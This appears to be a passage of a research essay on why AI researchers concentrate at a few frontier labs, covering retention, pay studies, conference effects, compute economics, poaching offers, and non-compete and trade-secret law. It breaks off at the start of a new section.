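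In early 2025, DeepMind kept new employees about as well as Anthropic did, and much better than OpenAI. Its retention may have worsened since then. A journalist recalled in Fortune (2026) that DeepMind used to brag that nobody ever left, and the well-known departures of summer 2026 are consistent with Zeki's data. But a few departures can't confirm a ratio calculated from thousands of people, and no second source has confirmed Zeki's 2026 figures. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* can be used to partly check growth, since it includes staff numbers and a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the advertisements don't show where the people hired came from.

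Headcount is also becoming a poorer guide to research talent as the labs turn into ordinary large businesses. Recruiters and other human resources staff made up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026).

### Concentration and a change of leaders

The evidence suggests that AI talent became more concentrated among listed firms up to 2022. The largest AI employers hired a growing share of the workers who changed jobs, although thin early records make the increase look bigger than it was. Among the frontier labs since then, talent seems to have spread from one leader to several.

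Zeki's growth rates show how DeepMind could lose share to newer labs without shrinking. Suppose DeepMind began with 1,000 research and engineering staff, OpenAI with 100 and Anthropic with 50. After four years at the rates Zeki reported, they would have about 2,600, 1,500 and 2,000. DeepMind would have more than doubled in size, but its share of the three labs' staff would have fallen from 87% to 42%.

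The starting numbers are invented, but Zeki found a similar shift in actual hiring. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Mistral and Anthropic gained the most from the change.

It is harder to say whether the leading labs together employ a growing share of all AI talent. In the example, the three labs' combined staff grew more than fivefold, probably much faster than the number of people in AI jobs generally. But Zeki's analysis covers only ten companies, so it can't show their share of a wider total. Li and colleagues cover thousands of companies but leave out the private labs and stop in 2022.

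The narrowest definition of AI talent includes only people with experience of training frontier models. Nearly all of them will have worked at a frontier lab, because hardly anyone else has enough compute to train such models. Under this definition, the concentration of talent in a few firms is close to true by definition, even with better data and even if thousands of people elsewhere could learn the same work given the chips.

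## What draws researchers to the same few firms?

Pay is the best-documented reason. US payroll records show that top salaries for AI researchers in industry rose far above those in universities, and that researchers moved into industry over the same years. Reputation has the next-best evidence, from a study of where researchers went to work after a leading conference accepted or rejected their papers. Access to compute comes third, because the case for it is persuasive but rests mostly on economic reasoning and what recruiters say. The appeal of working with particular colleagues comes fourth, supported by several good examples but no measurements. Belief in a lab's mission comes fifth, because most of the testimony is from employers. Freedom to publish comes last, since researchers have kept moving to firms where they publish much less.

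A lab that pays extremely well usually also has a lot of chips and many well-known researchers, so a list of who went where can't show which of the three attracted each researcher.

### Two decades of payroll records

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched the names and affiliations on published papers to Census Bureau payroll records, which show people's actual earnings and employers. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was AI or a close neighbour, such as computer vision or data science, so the group includes many people who have never worked on a large language model.

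| | 2001 | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who worked in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 1%, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |

The pay figures are in 2015 dollars. They include shares that employees had earned and stock options they had cashed in, but not options they still held, so they probably understate what the best-paid people in industry received. Even so, the gap between the two sectors at this level grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by only 75%.

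AI researchers who left a university for a company also saw their earnings rise 63% more over three years than those who moved to another university. Among all scientists, the difference was 23%. Over the 2010s and into the 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, and about 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside the university rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, while the share among researchers generally hardly changed.

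This is strong evidence that pay and departures rose together and that the people who left gained a lot, but weaker evidence about why they left. Someone who moved to Google for its chips would also have received a large raise, so their records would look the same as those of someone who moved for the raise.

### Did young researchers choose older firms, or did Google get older?

Akcigit and colleagues also found that after 2017, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved to an incumbent each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to any other company stayed at 2.6%. The economists connect this to the transformer, which was published in 2017 and suited companies that already had huge datasets and computing systems.

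They define an incumbent as a firm that is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. Google did not meet that definition in 2017, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin had founded it in September 1998. The Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, a guide to its business statistics, dates a firm from the oldest workplace it had when it began, even if the firm later buys an older company. If the study used the same rule, Google became an incumbent in 2018 or 2019. The study would count a young academic's move to Google in 2017 among the moves to other companies, but the same move in 2020 among the moves to incumbents.

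Relabelling Google can't explain the whole rise, because the share of young researchers who left for any company went from about 5.2% to 6.4%, and that total doesn't depend on how firms are labelled. But relabelling could explain why only the incumbents seemed to gain. Suppose Google hired 0.5% of young academic AI researchers in 2017. If we count Google as an incumbent throughout, moves to incumbents would have risen from 3.1% to 3.8% and moves to other companies from 2.1% to 2.6%, both increases of a little under a quarter.

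The 0.5% is a modest assumption. The study includes roughly 11,000 AI researchers at universities around 2017. Fewer than half were under 40, so 0.5% of them is about 25 people a year, and Google could easily have hired that many. Akcigit and colleagues name no companies and don't report a check for firms that turned 20 during the period. They could settle the question by giving each firm the same label in every year.

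The data end in 2021, before OpenAI and Anthropic grew large. Both would be labeled young companies, as would Meta, founded in 2004, for the whole period. The finding that young researchers turned to incumbents is therefore weak evidence of whether they were turning to the frontier labs. Applied in 2026, the same method would count a professor's move to Anthropic as a move away from the incumbents.

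### What a conference acceptance is worth

A researcher's reputation helps explain why several large firms pursue the same people. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists and defines the "top firms" as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Of the researchers who finished a doctorate in 2005, about 5% worked at one of these firms three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track university job. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

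Researchers who publish a lot might be the kind of people who want to work at Google anyway. To separate the effect of publishing from the traits of people who publish, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected papers public. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10. ICLR accepted more than 80% of papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, much of the decision depended on which editor handled them. A 2014 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, found that a second editor would have rejected about 60% of the papers the first had accepted.

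The researchers started with about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and excluded those who already worked at a top firm. They then gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups matched on reviewers' scores, age, gender, education, earlier publications and earlier jobs. The effect of acceptance is the difference in the share of each group that later joined a top firm. For example, if 10% of the accepted authors and 6% of the rejected authors had joined one after three years, the effect would be 4 percentage points.

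The actual effect was about 3 points after one year and 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. Other ways of matching the authors gave somewhat smaller figures, and Miserocchi and colleagues summarise the range as 2 to 6 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), at 9.4 points after three years. For established academics it was about 2 points.

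The average combines different effects for men and women. Among students and postdocs, acceptance made men more likely to join a top firm but did not help them get a tenure-track job. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within two years and had no lasting effect on joining a top firm. The study cannot show whether employers treated men and women differently or whether men and women wanted different jobs.

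Two researchers with equally good papers can therefore have different careers because an editor accepted only one of the papers. So the big firms were probably using the conference's decision to choose whom to hire. If all six use the same list of accepted papers, they will compete for the same few hundred people and overlook others who are about as good. Even after matching, though, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average, so they may have been a little better. Acceptance may also have given some authors the confidence to apply.

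Meeting recruiters doesn't seem to explain much of the effect. Companies that sponsor ICLR pay $5,000 to $100,000 and get a booth and a chance to hold recruiting events. Smaller sponsors had the same access to students and postdocs as the giants, but acceptance raised the chance of joining a smaller sponsor by only about 1 percentage point. The giants had more jobs to offer, though, and probably paid more.

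An employer's reputation can also attract people, including some who don't plan to stay. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), Chinese researchers used to see the country's biggest technology companies as the best places to end up, partly because a flagship project looked good on a CV. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left such companies in the year to November 2026, and the companies increasingly serve as training grounds. American researchers had a similar reason to spend a few years at Google Brain, because investors were ready to back anyone who had worked there.

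### Researchers move even though they publish less

Both studies found that researchers publish far fewer papers after they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues again compared people who left universities with people who moved between them. After three years, those who left were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points. Their patents rose by 530%, from only about 0.06 to roughly 0.4 per person a year.

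Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six top firms with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the first group was publishing 57% fewer papers, with 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in other parts of computer science. By their rough estimate, the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 other papers a year. They warn that the figure could be too high if people hurry to publish before they move, hoping a top firm will notice them.

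The effect on quality is less clear. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top firms became more likely to write a very highly cited AI paper, even as their total output fell. But *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which used a different database, found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to be less novel and less influential after they moved.

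Most researchers can't be joining companies for the freedom to publish if they publish less than half as many papers once they arrive. Researchers may still care about that freedom. Some of the extra pay could compensate them for publishing less, and university researchers who refused to publish less would not be among those who moved. In 2016, Ilya Sutskever thought openness would help OpenAI recruit, and he was probably right at a time when Google and Facebook also published freely. Ten years later, a researcher choosing between leading labs has less reason to compare their publication rules, because none of them lets its staff publish everything.

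### Why a lab with more chips can pay more

Neither study covers the years of nine-figure job offers. Differences in lab size help explain those offers, because a good idea is worth more to a lab that spends more on training. A method that cuts training costs by 5% saves $50 million on a $1 billion training run, but only $500,000 on a $10 million one. The bigger lab could pay the researcher who came up with it $10 million and still keep $40 million of the saving, while the smaller lab would lose money if it paid even $1 million.

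A lab's chips make its researchers' ideas more valuable, which lets the lab pay them more. The chips may also attract people who want to see their ideas tested on a large scale. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown two- to threefold every year for eight years, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs did grow at that rate, the value of a 5% saving grew just as fast.

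Final training runs are also only a small part of a lab's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only around 10% going to the final runs for models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Cutting the cost of the final runs by 5% would have saved about $25 million, while a method that made all of this work 5% cheaper would have saved about $250 million.

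In his 1981 work on superstars, the economist Sherwin Rosen described a more general version of this effect to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people are a poor substitute for one excellent person. Two fairly good concerts don't replace a great one, and a singer can reach millions of listeners at once, while a truck driver can make only one delivery at a time. In the US, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026).

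Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach all of its users, and ChatGPT alone has nearly a billion. A lab also can't replace its best researcher with two good ones if it only has enough chips for a limited number of experiments. Suppose it can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a star from three. A second very good researcher may find the same two results, in which case the lab would have to hire the star to get the third.

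In this example, more chips make each discovery more valuable, but labs pay so much for good judgement about how to use chips because chips are scarce. A lab with unlimited compute could run every experiment and would have less need of people with unusually good judgement.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that a star researcher at a frontier lab earns more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most colleagues and hundreds of times as much as a postdoc. If Rosen's theory applies, the star could be only slightly better than those colleagues. The pay gap would then be a poor measure of how much a lab loses when a famous researcher leaves, even though the lab had good reason to pay so much.

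The theory is hard to test, as Epoch AI admits, because nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality. Stars may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of expensive experiments at other labs. Or labs may overestimate how much better the best researchers are.

Recruiters in China give much the same reasons as Epoch AI. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a feature on the Chinese job market, they say that one failed experiment with a large model can waste more money than several researchers earn in a year. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, goes further and argues that employers are paying for insurance against what they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. On this view, the premium goes to researchers who specialise in AI's narrowest current bottleneck, and they could lose most of it when the bottleneck moves, even though they would be just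 as able as before.

Labs can also afford to hire some researchers who don't work out. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion combined on data centres and chips in 2026. A salary of $20 million is about 1/9,000 of the average company's planned spending.

### Few places to do the work

Compute also limits where researchers can go. According to ChinaTechNews, a recruiter told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Another recruiter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pre-training.

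Recruiters earn more when companies believe talent is scarce, so the figure of 200 may be an exaggeration, but the general point is sound. A biologist who dislikes one university can do similar work at a hundred others, but someone who wants to train the largest models may have only a handful of possible employers. That person will end up at one of them even if none is especially attractive.

### Meta's offers

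In 2025 Meta tested how far money alone could go. It already had plenty of chips, but its models had fallen behind, so it offered extraordinary pay to researchers at other labs. Reports of the amounts vary:

- Two people told Newcomer about offers that ranged from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, mostly in shares.
- *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the largest packages at as much as $300 million over four years.
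- Bloomberg reported a package worth $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

The best-known figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is also the least certain. Sam Altman said Meta had offered bonuses of that size to OpenAI's staff. A Meta spokesman called such statements false and said people had misrepresented the company's pay packages. Both sides had an interest in what they said, since Altman stood to gain if Meta looked desperate and Meta didn't want every applicant to expect that much.

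Meta's pay offers attracted researchers but did not reliably keep them. By one count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The second figure includes many ordinary departures, and nobody knows how many more would have left if Meta had paid less.

Andrew Tulloch's case shows that headline pay figures can mislead. He spent 11 years at Meta before moving to OpenAI and then helping to found Thinking Machines Lab. According to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Meta offered him a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion, but only with the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. He refused, returned to Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed, and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that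 Tulloch had delayed leaving until the company launched its new family of models.

Tulloch then went to Anthropic to work on training and running models more efficiently, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). A small percentage saving from such work is worth most to a lab with a great deal of compute. The theory of superstar pay can therefore explain why several labs wanted him, but not why he preferred Anthropic.

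Pay in China is lower, though reports disagree about how high it goes. ChinaTechNews reports that pay packages for elite specialists have reached 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million. 智能涌现 reports that a few people at each company get more than 100 million yuan, and that 10 to 20 people at each of the largest companies get more than 10 million. Doctoral interns can earn 5,000 yuan a day, about half of what such interns earned in a month two years earlier.

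### When colleagues move together

Axios reported in June 2026 that one or two important hires can bring in others, and that a major departure can lead to more. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose ten researchers work at the same lab, and each would pay $100,000 a year to work with each of the others. The first to leave for a rival gives up nine colleagues, so the rival has to offer an extra $900,000. The second gives up eight and regains one, so needs only $700,000. Once five have left, the sixth has more colleagues to rejoin at the rival than to leave behind, and would accept a pay cut of up to $100,000 to follow them. A rival that hired all ten at once would pay none of these premiums.

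In several recent cases, colleagues moved to the same firm. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two main AlphaFold 3 authors, joined Anthropic after John Jumper did, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). In 2025 Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI's Zurich office, and all three had worked at Google before, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI ‘More Proactively’ Overhauling Executive Pay Structure Amid Meta’s Raid*. ChinaTechNews reported that of nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main AI research team over the past year, about 30 went to Tencent.

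None of these cases proves that people followed one another. DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold scientists to other projects, so all three could have left for the same reason. Tencent may have made 30 separate offers. The slight tendency of firms with many past AI hires to attract even more doesn't prove it either.

Pay and compute can explain where four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab ended up, but loyalty to colleagues can't. The four had known one another well enough to start a company, yet they ended up at four different large labs. By September 2026 Tulloch had left Meta for Anthropic, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz had gone from OpenAI to Google and Meta. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July, and within two days the press reported that she was joining OpenAI.

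### Mission, and what researchers say they want

No published survey appears to have asked researchers at frontier labs to rank their reasons for choosing an employer, so the closest evidence is news reporting. According to Axios, the most sought-after people weigh the possible financial rewards, access to compute, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Axios doesn't say how many people its reporters spoke to or which reason usually matters most. Less famous researchers have been blunter about money in interviews. One told 智能涌现 about a friend who turned down an offer of more than 2 million yuan from ByteDance because another AI company offered more than 3 million and a higher rank.

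Anthropic makes the strongest claims about its mission, which is to develop AI safely. When some of its staff turned down offers from Meta in 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", Fortune reported. Refusing a very large offer is better evidence of belief in the mission than anything a person says in an interview. But Anthropic's employees also owned shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so they may have given up much less than Meta offered. Anthropic also kept almost the same share of its recent hires for two years as DeepMind, which emphasized its mission much less when recruiting.

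A year later Amodei seemed less sure. A source told Axios that he had become worried that new employees were joining for the money, and The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that every applicant has a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, says the question is what candidates would do if the stock fell to zero. Applicants who want the shares have good reason to answer as a believer in the mission would, so the interview is unlikely to tell the two apart.

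A planned stock market listing would be a better test. Once employees can sell their shares freely, those who came mainly for the money will have less reason to stay, so the number who leave in the following year or two should give some idea of how many there were.

Researchers' beliefs can also lead them to leave. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned out of fear that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control, 凤凰网科技 reported. A higher salary or more chips would not draw a researcher with that worry to another frontier lab.

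## Can a firm stop its researchers, or what they know, from leaving?

In California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer cannot use a contract to keep a researcher from joining a competitor. In Britain, an employer can often delay the new job by several months. In both places, people who leave must keep their old employer's secrets but can take their skill and experience with them.

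### Non-compete clauses and California's ban

A non-compete clause in an employment contract forbids someone who leaves from working for a competitor, or founding one, for a set period. A confidentiality agreement lets people take any job as long as they keep the old employer's secrets. Employers like non-competes partly because it is easier to find out where an engineer works than what the engineer has told new colleagues.

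California has banned non-compete agreements since 1872. The statute voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, and the state's supreme court refused in 2008 to make an exception for narrow non-competes. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for an employer to try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it outside California. The main exception is for people who sell a business, because buyers would pay much less for a company if the seller could open a competing one nearby.

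### Saxenian and Gilson on Silicon Valley

AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology belt around Boston, in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*. Both were leading centres of electronics in the 1970s, but by the end of the 1980s Silicon Valley was well ahead. Saxenian attributed this mostly to culture. Boston's big computer makers did most things in-house and expected employees to stay. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, kept in touch with former colleagues and founded companies, so a solution found at one firm soon reached others.

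Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that the culture arose because California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce non-competes. He also explained why firms would not have adopted California's rule on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten similar firms loses 5 a year when leavers take ideas to competitors and gains 8 from the ideas that new hires bring. Each firm is 3 better off than if nobody could move. But a firm that could lock in its own staff while hiring freely from the others would gain the full 8. Without a ban, all ten would therefore use non-competes, nobody would move, and each firm would lose the 3.

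The statute is much older than the electronics industry, so California can't have adopted it in response to Silicon Valley's success. But Silicon Valley and Boston differ in many other ways, and Boston's firms had bet on minicomputers just before personal computers replaced them. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer compared more regions. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states, and about as often as those elsewhere in California. That fits Gilson's argument, but they found no such difference outside the computer industry, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

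### What happened when states changed the law

Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature passed an antitrust act that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Employers could then enforce the clauses, and since nobody had lobbied for the change, it was unlikely to be a response to anything in the job market. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors before and after the repeal, recording a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes.

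Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of inventors changed employers in a given period before 1985, both in Michigan and in the comparison states. Afterwards, 11% do so in Michigan and 12% elsewhere. Mobility has risen in Michigan, but it is about 8% lower than if Michigan had followed the other states. The actual estimate was also about 8%. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields and for those whose skills were most useful to their existing employer.

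This is good evidence that non-competes reduce movement, though 8% is a modest effect. The method can't detect moves by people who never patented again. The researchers also had to adjust for the ups and downs of the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

Two later studies used the same repeal to track where people went. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that inventors became more likely to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the effect was strongest for those whose work had the most impact. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less. Non-competes can therefore lead some of a region's best people to leave and push others into work that uses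 their skills less.

Bans on non-competes have increased job mobility and pay. Oregon banned them for low-wage workers in 2008, and Lipsitz and Starr (2020), in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements*, found that people there changed jobs more often and earned more afterward. Hawaii's 2015 ban applied only to technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated that it raised their mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

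None of these studies concerns AI researchers. Hawaii's technology workers are the closest, but few of them could have had as many employers to choose from as a Gemini engineer has. The effect on AI researchers could be larger, because they are highly specialized and nearly every firm that wants them competes with the one they are leaving. It could also be smaller, because a rich lab can afford to hire someone and wait for the noncompete to expire.

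### DeepMind's contracts in Britain

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate business interests, as TechSpot explains. In 2025, former DeepMind employees described the London lab's non-competes to Business Insider. Two of them said that six-month clauses were common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and that senior researchers had received year-long clauses, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Some people spent the time on garden leave, receiving full salary but not allowed to start work elsewhere. Google called its rules standard market practice.

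The terms had become public that March, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He advised people not to sign such contracts. As an executive at a competitor, he had an interest in making DeepMind's staff easier to hire.

Delaying a researcher's move protects some kinds of knowledge much better than others. Suppose that half of what a researcher knows about a lab's unreleased models goes out of date every four months. After six months about 35% of it is still useful, and after a year about 13%. Judgement about which experiments are worth running lasts much longer, so after a year the new employer still gets most of what it wanted, and the old employer has paid a year's salary for no work.

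The clauses have not stopped people from leaving. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind, Nolan reported. It is less clear whether the clauses slowed departures. One test would be to compare how often DeepMind's researchers in London and in California leave for competitors, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Google relaxed a different restriction in November 2026. DeepMind's British contracts banned staff for life from disparaging the company, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over its military work, campaigned against the clause. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports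 that by 1 December Google was looking at changing existing contracts too. No report says that DeepMind has given up its non-competes. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes the change for new hires as an end to "post-employment restrictions", but the dispute was about criticism.

The British government may restrict non-compete clauses. A previous government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but passed no law before the 2024 election, according to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*. The present government opened a new consultation in November 2025. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) lists options including a complete ban, as in California, and a ban for people who earn less than a threshold, perhaps £125,140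 a year. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) favoured a ban below a threshold and a legal limit on the length of clauses for people above it. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the government does not appear to have made a decision.

A complete ban on non-competes would free everyone at DeepMind. But many of its senior researchers probably earn more than £125,140, so a ban that applied only below that salary would not help them unless the law also limited how long non-competes could last. A three-month limit would halve the common six-month clause.

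### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them, but a Texas court blocked it that August, ruling that the agency lacked the authority. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026.

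The agency now challenges individual employers. In June 2026 it finalized an order against Rollins, a pest-control company that had barred nearly all its workers from the industry for two years, typically within 75 miles of where they had worked. The order freed more than 18,000 people. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a non-compete is unlawful if it harms competition more than it helps, counting only benefits that the employer could not get by a much less restrictive method. Rollins's non-competes failed this test because its technicians knew no secrets and its methods were on the internet.

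A frontier lab would have a much better defence than Rollins. Ferguson accepts that a non-compete can protect confidential know-how that other agreements can't easily protect, and the Rollins order exempts senior leaders who make policy and are eligible for shares. Most AI researchers don't make company policy, but they know valuable secrets. State law therefore still decides whether a lab can hold them to a non-compete. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* reports that the recent state limits mostly concern healthcare workers.

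### What trade secret law protects

Trade secret law applies in California too. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's source code, its exact mixture of training data, or the results of an unpublished experiment could qualify. A researcher's general skill does not, so someone who has learned to tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail can use that ability anywhere.

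The boundary is less clear for what people remember. Suppose a researcher spent six months at one lab proving that a promising method doesn't work. The results belong to the lab, but the researcher can hardly recommend the method honestly to a new employer. Courts in some states have stopped people from taking jobs in which they would inevitably use an old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that approach, which would amount to a non-compete that the employee never signed.

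In Google's best-known case, Anthony Levandowski, who worked on its self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Downloads are much easier to prove than conversations because they leave a record.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Even a record of downloads may not be enough to win a suit against the new employer. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI took confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she thought the evidence could point to theft by former employees, but that xAI had sued the wrong party.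 Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) explains that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used any stolen secrets once they worked there.

The second version of the complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to learn what Li knew about them. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI file another. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking candidates about past work is routine and that a ruling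 for xAI could expose any employer that did it to a lawsuit. OpenAI said that Li never worked there. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

To win, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets, according to a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*. A firm can search its own computers for suspicious downloads, but it can't search a competitor's, and it usually can't demand the competitor's documents unless its complaint survives the first stage of the case. Lin was judging whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, so her rulings don't establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. But they make it hard for a lab to sue a competitor simply because several of its engineers have gone there.

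### Shares that vest over time

Where firms can't legally stop people from leaving, they can pay them to stay. Most technology companies grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages, commonly over four years, and lose the rest if they leave early. Someone with $8 million of shares vesting in equal yearly parts over four years gives up $6 million by leaving after one year. If the share price has tripled by then, they give up $18 million.

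Vesting therefore retains people best at companies whose value is rising fast, which may be one reason so few people leave Anthropic. It works badly when a competitor's shares seem likely to rise faster. An employee who gives up $6 million of Google shares for $6 million of shares in a younger lab comes out ahead if the lab's value doubles and Google's doesn't.

A competitor can also replace what a recruit loses by leaving. In the example, that would cost $6 million, a serious expense for a start-up with $50 million but a trivial one for a firm that spends billions on chips. Competition for staff can weaken vesting too. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped requiring new employees to work for a minimum period before any of their shares vested.

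### When free movement spreads knowledge, and when it concentrates it

Gilson's argument works best when firms are similar enough to gain and lose people at about the same rate. Suppose five labs have 20 researchers each, and a tenth of the researchers change labs every year. If the moves are spread evenly, each lab stays at about 20 people and keeps learning from the other four. But suppose one lab can outbid the rest, so that every year it hires a tenth of the researchers at each of the other four and loses none of its own. After five years it has about 53 of the 100 researchers, and the others have about 12 each. The richest lab has learned from all the others, which have learned nothing from it.

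The law is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from money. Real labs fall somewhere in between. People leave even the richest firms, often to found new ones, and they take know-how that a firm can't keep by delaying its papers. But a California start-up can't use non-competes to stop a richer firm from hiring its researchers, and Google can't use them to stop its researchers from leaving for start-ups.

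Enforcing non-competes would not clearly help small labs, though. Their staff would be harder to poach, but the labs would also find it harder to hire experienced people from Google or OpenAI, and some founders could not have started their labs when they did. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar were free to found two companies in a row, but that same freedom let larger firms hire them away from the second.

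## How do large firms hire back the people who left?

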